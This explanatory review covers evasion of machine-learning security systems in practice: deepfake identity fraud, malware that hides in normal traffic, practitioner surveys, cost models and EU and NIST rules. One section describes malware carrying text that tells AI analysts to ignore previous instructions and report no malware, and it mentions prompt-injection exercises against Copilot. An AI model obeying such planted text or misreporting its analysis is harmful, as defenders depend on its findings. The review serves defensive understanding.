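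Growth in the catalogue is also weak evidence that attacks are increasing. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes more than 20 new case studies to a project with 16 member organisations, including banks and security vendors. The project also expanded coverage of language models and AI agents, and nearly all of the latest 30 cases concern them. Attacks can take years to appear in the catalogue. MITRE added the phishing pages of July 2022 in September 2025.

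### Video that never passed through a camera

When someone proves their identity with a phone, the app usually runs two checks on what the camera captures. A recognition model decides whether the face belongs to the right person, and a liveness check looks for signs, such as blinking, that the camera is facing a living person and not a photograph.

According to MITRE, two people in China defeated such a system at the Shanghai tax office. They bought personal details and sharp photographs of other people on an online black market, and used the details to open accounts in the tax system. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with added effects such as blinking. Modified phones fed these videos to the app in place of the camera's picture. They set up a shell company and sent invoices through the tax system to supposed clients. MITRE puts the proceeds at $77 million since 2018.

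This is usually called an injection attack, because the fake enters the system after the camera. In a presentation attack, the criminals would have held something up to the lens. The added blinking got the video past the software that checked for a live person, and the app wrongly treated the video as coming from the phone's camera. The recognition model may not have made a mistake, because the face in the video did belong to the person whose identity the criminals had stolen. Training that model on adversarial examples would not have stopped them.

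An attacker who replaces the camera's picture with a video file also avoids the main obstacle for printed patterns, because they can set every pixel exactly, as most laboratory attacks assume. The Shanghai criminals could in principle have added a calculated perturbation, but they apparently didn't need one.

In the California case, which was simpler still, one man obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in wigs. He then verified each identity with ID.me, an online identity-checking company, by taking a selfie in the same wig. The face match was again correct, since both pictures showed the same man. The weak point was the check on whether the licence was genuine. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021, and the state approved dozens of them. His payments averaged about $19,000 per claim filed,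 counting those that failed. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

Injection attacks seem to have become easier since 2018. In 2024, researchers at Cato Networks, a security company, found a tool called ProKYC on sale to criminals. It creates a forged identity document and a matching video of the same face, for opening accounts at services such as cryptocurrency exchanges. The same year, iProov, which sells face verification, replaced the camera's picture with a live face-swapped video on an unmodified phone. Both companies benefit if customers worry about such attacks, and MITRE doesn't report how many frauds criminals have committed with either method.

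### Intruders who look like ordinary users

Intruders can avoid malware detectors by "living off the land", which means attacking without malware, using tools already on the victim's computers, such as those that administrators use to run commands on many machines. An intruder who uses a stolen password also appears in the logs as a real employee. Much of the activity then looks normal, so the intruder needs less of the padding that Goyal and colleagues added to their provenance graphs.

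An article on The Hacker News illustrates how common this is with a figure from CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report, according to which 81% of attacks involve no malware. The article's summary introduces the figure with "Mimicry is the new normal". CrowdStrike sells security software. The article came from Corelight, which sells a product that monitors networks for unusual behaviour, and it ends by recommending that kind of product.

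The figure may be accurate, but it shows that file scanners alone would miss many attacks, not how many of those attacks mimic normal behavior well enough to get past an anomaly detector. An intruder who logs in with an employee's stolen password at three in the morning and copies a whole database uses no malware, but behaves nothing like the employee.

A company's records also depend on which attacks it counts. If it counts only those that got past its first line of defence, and its scanner is good at stopping malware, the records may include little malware.

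| Type of attack | Attempts | Stopped at once | Counted as attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With malware | 800 | 95% | 40 |
| Without malware | 200 | 15% | 170 |

In this invented example, 170 of the 210 counted attacks, or 81%, involve no malware, although only a fifth of all attempts were malware-free. A better scanner would raise the percentage further, even if the criminals changed nothing. If CrowdStrike also counts blocked attempts, the scanner's performance doesn't affect the percentage. Anyone who quotes the figure should therefore say what the total includes.

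Corelight also claims that AI agents now watch a network's behaviour and continually adjust their own traffic to fool anomaly detectors, for example by sending data during busy periods. This would be a modern form of the packet-blending attack that Fogla and colleagues tested in 2006. The claim is technically plausible, but Corelight's article includes no incident of this kind. The cases it does include involve simpler imitation. In the Shai Hulud v2 worm, which Microsoft's researchers analysed, attackers altered hundreds of software packages so that programs for stealing developers' passwords looked like ordinary updates.

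MITRE's catalogue contains a better-documented case of hiding in normal traffic. In 2025 Microsoft's incident responders investigated a spying operation in which intruders had been inside the victim's systems for several months. A hidden program called SesameOp received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, which lets software use the company's models, and sent stolen data back the same way. A network monitor would have recorded connections to a well-known service that many companies use.

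This resembles a mimicry attack, but the intruders did not need to model the detector because they imitated normal traffic by choosing a common destination. Check Point, another security company, showed in February 2026 that the same idea can work through the public web pages of AI assistants, without an account that a defender could ask the provider to close. MITRE's description of the SesameOp case does not include which detectors the victim used, so the intruders may have evaded an anomaly detector for months, or the victim may not have had one.

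Another incident combined the two kinds of imitation. In July 2025 Ukrainian authorities reported malware called LAMEHUG, which they attributed to APT28, a group backed by the Russian state. It arrived by email from a real government account that the attackers had taken over, and it used a language model to write its commands. MITRE notes that this may make the malware harder to detect, presumably because the commands can differ each time and a fixed signature would not match them all. MITRE doesn't report a test of this.

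Rules that look for particular commands also match the work of administrators. Corelight suggests looking for unusual login times and data transfers, which limits what intruders can do unnoticed. Suppose an employee normally downloads 200 megabytes a day and an intruder using the same account wants 50 gigabytes. Staying within the employee's usual amount would take 250 days. A spy who can remain unnoticed for months may accept that delay, but a criminal who wants a quick ransom probably won't.

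### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Some analysts now ask a language model to read a suspicious program and explain what it does. The model receives both its instructions and the program's contents as text, and it can mistake part of the contents for an instruction. Placing text in a file, web page or email to exploit this is called prompt injection.

In June 2025 Check Point's researchers found a malware sample containing text meant to make AI models miss it. Someone in the Netherlands had uploaded the sample to VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files with antivirus companies. The text instructed any model reading the program to ignore its previous instructions, carry out a harmless task and report that it had found no malware. It had no effect on the models the researchers tried.

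The sample was also incomplete in other ways. It ran several checks to see whether it was on an isolated test computer, and it collected files, but it only displayed their contents instead of sending them to anyone. MITRE describes it as a prototype and mentions no victim, but still classifies it as an incident. The author may have been experimenting, since an attacker with a working tool has little reason to upload it to a service that passes files to antivirus companies.

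The method resembles the attack on Cylance, but Ashkenazy and Zini could check how their added text changed the score. Without knowing the model or its instructions, this malware's author could only hope that it would follow a direct order.

One failed prototype is weak evidence that AI analysis tools are safe. Most of the exercises MITRE has added since late 2025 involve prompt injection, and many of these succeeded against email assistants, coding tools and other products that read text from strangers. In one, researchers made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data by sending an email that the user never had to open. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that criminals used it. A tool built to analyse malware may be better protected, because its designers expect hostile files, but Check Point tested only one piece of text on the models it chose.

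Defenders also have an advantage here that they lack against most evasion, because harmless programs seldom contain instructions to an AI on how to judge them. A simple rule that searches for such instructions should therefore raise few false alarms. The attacker can disguise the wording, but only in ways the language model can still interpret.

### Attacks that never reach a record

An evasion attack that works perfectly raises no alarm. Defenders learn of it only if something else gives it away, such as missing money or a later mistake by the attacker. Records of real attacks therefore overrepresent crude attacks. Suppose criminals make 1,000 crude attacks and 100 carefully calculated ones, and defenders eventually discover 20% of the crude ones but only 1% of the others. The records will then show 200 crude attacks and one calculated attack, a ratio of 200 to 1 when the true ratio is 10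 to 1.

This bias is a reason for caution about the lack of gradient attacks in the records, but it isn't evidence that such attacks are happening. Cato's researchers found ProKYC because its makers had to advertise it to buyers. MITRE's catalogue contains no similar case of criminals selling software that calculates perturbations against a security product, which is modest evidence that criminal demand is small. It is weaker evidence about governments, which can develop such tools privately and have no need to sell them.

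Many attacks that defenders discover also never become public. A bank that loses money to a fake video may keep quiet out of embarrassment, or because it worries that a detailed account could help other criminals. The California fraud is unusually well documented because it involved public money and ended in a prosecution. A private company might not have disclosed a similar loss.

Other biases increase the count. Security vendors tend to publish findings that make their products look necessary, and researchers publish successful demonstrations more readily than failed ones. Vendors also collect data mainly from their own customers, who may differ from the many organisations that buy no such protection. These biases don't cancel out predictably, because they affect different kinds of attack. For example, some fraud goes uncounted because victims don't report it, while researchers eager to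 publish add exercises involving AI agents to the record.

A security company could reduce the largest bias by examining inputs that its detector allowed, as well as those it could not classify with confidence. Random sampling would take a lot of work. If one allowed page in 10,000 were an evasive phishing page, a review of 4,600 pages, the number Apruzzese and colleagues read, would have about a 63% chance of finding none. Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 pages for a 95% chance of finding even one. It would take less work to start from pages that victims or banks later reported as phishing and pick out those the detector had scored as clearly harmless. This sample would still miss attacks that victims never noticed, but it would include complete successes, which the July 2022 study could not find.

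## Surveys, practitioners' accounts and official rules

An anonymous questionnaire can reach people who would never publish an account of an attack on their employer. But respondents can only report attacks they noticed, and people who answer questions about AI security are often already interested in it.

### What practitioners report

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews that Microsoft staff held at 28 organisations, each with the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. The staff looked for organisations with fairly mature machine learning. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity companies, and none was a startup.

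All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. But only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried most about targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that toolkits from large companies, such as Google's TensorFlow, already resisted such attacks.

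The interviewers reported that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models. Their table shows 22 without protection and three with it. The other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer, so the figure of 25 seems to count them as lacking tools.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would affect each organisation most. Ten answers named poisoning and two named adversarial examples, while nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world. The published counts add up to 29, but the study covered 28 organisations, so at least one count is wrong. They suggest that poisoning ranked high because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive messages. The low rank of adversarial examples is weak evidence of how often they occur, because the question was about damage and few of these organisations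 ran cameras, cars or drones.

Boenisch and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners in 2021. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), almost two-thirds rated security as important or very important, but 24% had never heard of any of the four kinds of attack listed, including evasion. Later papers differ on whether 72 or 83 people took part.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) collected 139 anonymous questionnaires for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the largest of these surveys. They recruited first among their own contacts and then by direct message to members of online communities for practitioners. One community was for users of a toolbox for testing models against attacks, which probably brought in people who knew more than average about the subject. Nine other people looked at the questionnaire and declined, mostly because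 they knew too little or thought it irrelevant to their work.

Twenty-four people (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems at least once. Grosse and colleagues asked them to describe what had happened.

| What the 24 people described | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning of training data | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security incidents, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
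| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion reports concerned self-driving vehicles that misread their surroundings, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third concerned job seekers who submitted many applications to learn what worked. The 139 people therefore reported at most one deliberate evasion attack.

That count omits the most convincing account of evasion, which one respondent gave in answer to a different question. The respondent wrote that users of their service tested comments to find what set off its spam and abuse filters, then shared the results with each other. This is a black-box attack carried out by hand, but someone who deals with it every week may think of it as ordinary spam, so respondents probably left out similar cases when asked about "circumvention". The sample also included only 15 people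 from IT security companies, who rated evasion as more relevant than other respondents did.

Gartner, a market research firm, predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. Grosse and colleagues' respondents described nothing close to that share.

Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, report a much higher rate. They interviewed six people at banks and consultancies in early 2025 and then circulated a questionnaire, mainly within the same organisations, which 14 people completed. Five of the 14 (35.7%) said they had directly encountered attacks such as evasion or poisoning, although the paper's abstract gives 28.6%, which would be four people. Several respondents may have worked for the same institution, so the five reports could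 describe fewer than five incidents. Only eight of the 14 gave finance as their sector. Karaosman and colleagues say the figures can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

Their interviews are more informative. Banks often get AI features bundled with a vendor's other products, and one consultant said that many of these features stay switched off or run only in test environments. Analysts still rely on fixed rules, partly because they stop paying attention to alerts that nobody can explain. In such a bank, an attacker who evades the learned model may gain nothing, because nobody acts on its alarms.

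Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni message board. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. The pattern is plausible, but with 12 people and six statistical tests, the two results for security (p = 0.017 and 0.035) could easily be due to chance.

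### Four layers at Facebook

When Apruzzese and colleagues wrote about the gap between research and practice, one of them worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops spam, for example a pornographic picture with a link that the sender wants people to click. A post has to get past four layers:

- **Automation.** Software checks whether a program is performing the action. This layer also blocks attackers who send the system many test posts in a short time.
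- **Access.** Posting requires an account, so the system looks for fake accounts, stolen accounts and stolen access tokens.
- **Activity.** Spammers have to behave differently from ordinary users to reach many people. The system examines how an account connects to others, which actions it takes and how fast.
- **Application.** Models inspect the content itself for things like nudity, hate speech or terrorism.

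Most research on evasion tests attacks on a content model alone. If a spam filter has four layers, including a content model, and each independently misses 30% of spam, about eight of every 1,000 spam posts get past all four. If the spammer finds a perturbation that fools the content model every time, about 27 get through. With the content model as the only defense, the same perturbation would raise the number from 300 to 1,000.

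A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, so they don't know what to change. The layers also share information. If the access layer finds an account slightly suspicious, the activity layer may allow it fewer actions per hour. A separate step then chooses the response, which may be to delete the post, ban the user, require a test that is hard for software to pass, or wait. Two identical posts can therefore get different responses, which makes it harder to estimate a gradient from the responses.

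In practice, the layers aren't independent. Someone who posts one forbidden picture by hand, from an account they have used for years, passes the automation, access and activity layers at once, leaving only the content model. Facebook's design is better at limiting how much abuse one person can commit than at preventing a single violation. The description comes from the company and gives no detection rates. Having several layers doesn't guarantee success, since one team in the 2020 malware contest got all 50 programs past a detector that had them.

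### What evasion costs

In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples weren't the company's first priority. Konstantin Berlin, who led the team, added an economic argument, which Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. He wrote that cybercrime is a business, and that calculating the perturbation costs little compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no "obvious watermarks", shared traits by which a defender could recognise them all. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale, forcing the criminals to rewrite their tool.

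An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. A tool costs $20,000 to build, altering each file costs a few cents, and the altered files earn $1,000 an hour until the defender finds what they have in common. If the defender takes five hours, the criminal loses $15,000. Calculating the alterations ten times faster would save almost nothing, but hiding the common trait for another 15 hours would let the criminal break even.

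The argument doesn't cover a spy who needs to get one file onto one computer. That attack leaves no series of files to compare, and it may be worth far more than the tool costs. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides were talking about different attackers, since companies plan for attacks at scale and researchers often imagine subtle ones. Berlin was writing in 2022, and software that writes code has since made tools cheaper to build. This weakens his argument, though the software helps defenders too. A company that sells detectors also has some reason to play down their weaknesses.

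Whether to pay for a robust model can also be put as a calculation. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. A share p of inputs are attacks, an ordinary error costs cₙ, and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. The expected costs per input are then:

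ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error do equal harm, the two models do the same total harm when z = Ap, where z is the accuracy the robust model gives up, A is the standard model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and one attack in 100 inputs, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points, so its accuracy must be above 94.05%. If a successful attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even loss is kpA / (1 − p + kp).

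| Cost of a successful attack, in ordinary errors | Acceptable loss if 1 input in 100 is an attack | Acceptable loss if 1 in 100,000 is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 points | 0.001 points |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 0.01 points |
| 100 | 48 points | 0.1 points |

The last column fits the network with a million events and ten attacks a day, even if all ten are evasive. The owner of that network could accept a loss of nearly one point, or about 9,400 more errors a day, only if a successful attack cost at least 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The middle column may be more realistic for a bank that checks loan applications and loses large sums to each fraud.

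The calculation favours the robust model because it assumes the model stops all attacks, which real ones don't. It also leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing. They conclude that most companies should change the system around the model instead. A company can require a verified account or a credit card before anyone gets a prediction, add rules written by hand, and retrain every few months so that an attack stops working before it has paid for itself. It can also have experts check a random sample of decisions to estimate p. If a sample of 300 contains no attacks, p is probably below 1%.

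They apply this to eight published cases. The tax office in Shanghai, for example, could have registered people in person and given them a cryptographic key, which would have made the forged face videos useless. But for Cylance, they found that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies, because anyone could install the antivirus product and study its model at home. Companies whose data or model has already been stolen are in a similar position. Both exceptions matter for security software, which often runs on millions of computers that its vendors don't control.

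### Attackers who learn

Researchers usually answer the economic argument by saying that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. Cryptographers call this rule Kerckhoffs's principle, and design ciphers that stay safe when the enemy knows everything except the key. Criminals may not calculate perturbations today, but they could start once their simpler methods fail. In the Twitter discussion, Battista Biggio argued more modestly that this kind of research makes attacks harder and shows that models don't learn what people expect them to, even if it never defeats a complete product.

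Raff and colleagues accept much of this. They write that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They recommend that governments, banks, and companies that supply models to others use robust models, starting with the riskiest uses, because these organizations have the most determined attackers or pass their weaknesses on to many customers.

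The reply is a better argument for testing models than for buying defences. A white-box test costs far less than replacing the model with a robust one that makes more mistakes in daily use. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly suggest that a company first estimate how likely an attack is from what the attacker would gain and spend, then estimate the damage, and only then decide whether a defence is worth its price. The likelihood is the least reliable of these estimates because it depends on records that miss the most successful attacks.

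### What researchers test

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021.

| What the 88 papers did | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Studied attacks rather than defences | 72% |
| Considered evasion | 52% |
| Tested only deep learning | 89% |
| Used image data | 63% |
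| Used malware, phishing or intrusion data | 5% |
| Experimented on real machine-learning systems | 20% |
| Never mentioned economics or cost | 27% |

Five per cent of the 88 papers is about four, even though the conferences are devoted to security. Companies often keep their data in tables and use decision trees or other simpler models, so the focus on deep learning leaves many detectors in use untested. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper can be sound by itself. Readers go wrong when they treat the papers together as a picture of the risk. Specialised workshops and journals may contain more work on malware and network traffic than these four conferences.

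In a 2025 review, Karaosman and colleagues searched for work from 2019 to 2025 on AI that gathers and analyses information about cyberthreats to financial institutions. They found 330 records and kept 12. Only one of the 12 reported a pilot or a system in use, and two analysed risks specific to AI, such as poisoned data.

### What official texts ask for

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*. Its authors include Hyrum Anderson, who helped to start the evasion contests. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For models that classify or predict, the main groups are evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. Systems that generate text or images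 have their own groups, including prompt injection, so malware that carries a message for an AI analyst counts as prompt injection even though its purpose is evasion.

NIST's report on adversarial machine learning singles out adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a model mathematically, as defences against evasion. According to the report, all three reduce accuracy or require more computing. The report is voluntary guidance that gives companies and regulators common terms but sets no minimum level of robustness for products.

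Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err, which the article calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article specifies no test or minimum score, so a developer could not comply just by quoting a score on a benchmark such as AutoAttack.

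These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. An amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 15 will also not apply to most of the detectors that attackers want to evade. The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out AI that detects financial fraud and biometric systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a camera at a staff entrance. A recital says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, which also excludes most malware and intrusion detectors. The list does include systems that search crowds for wanted people, so the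 law will cover attacks on them, such as a printed pattern that defeats the camera.

A bank security officer told Karaosman and colleagues that auditors won't accept a system's conclusion if the bank can't explain how the system reached it. But an explainable model can still be easy to evade. The spam filter that adds up three words is explainable, and a spammer who knows how it works can see that writing "meeting" helps a message get through.
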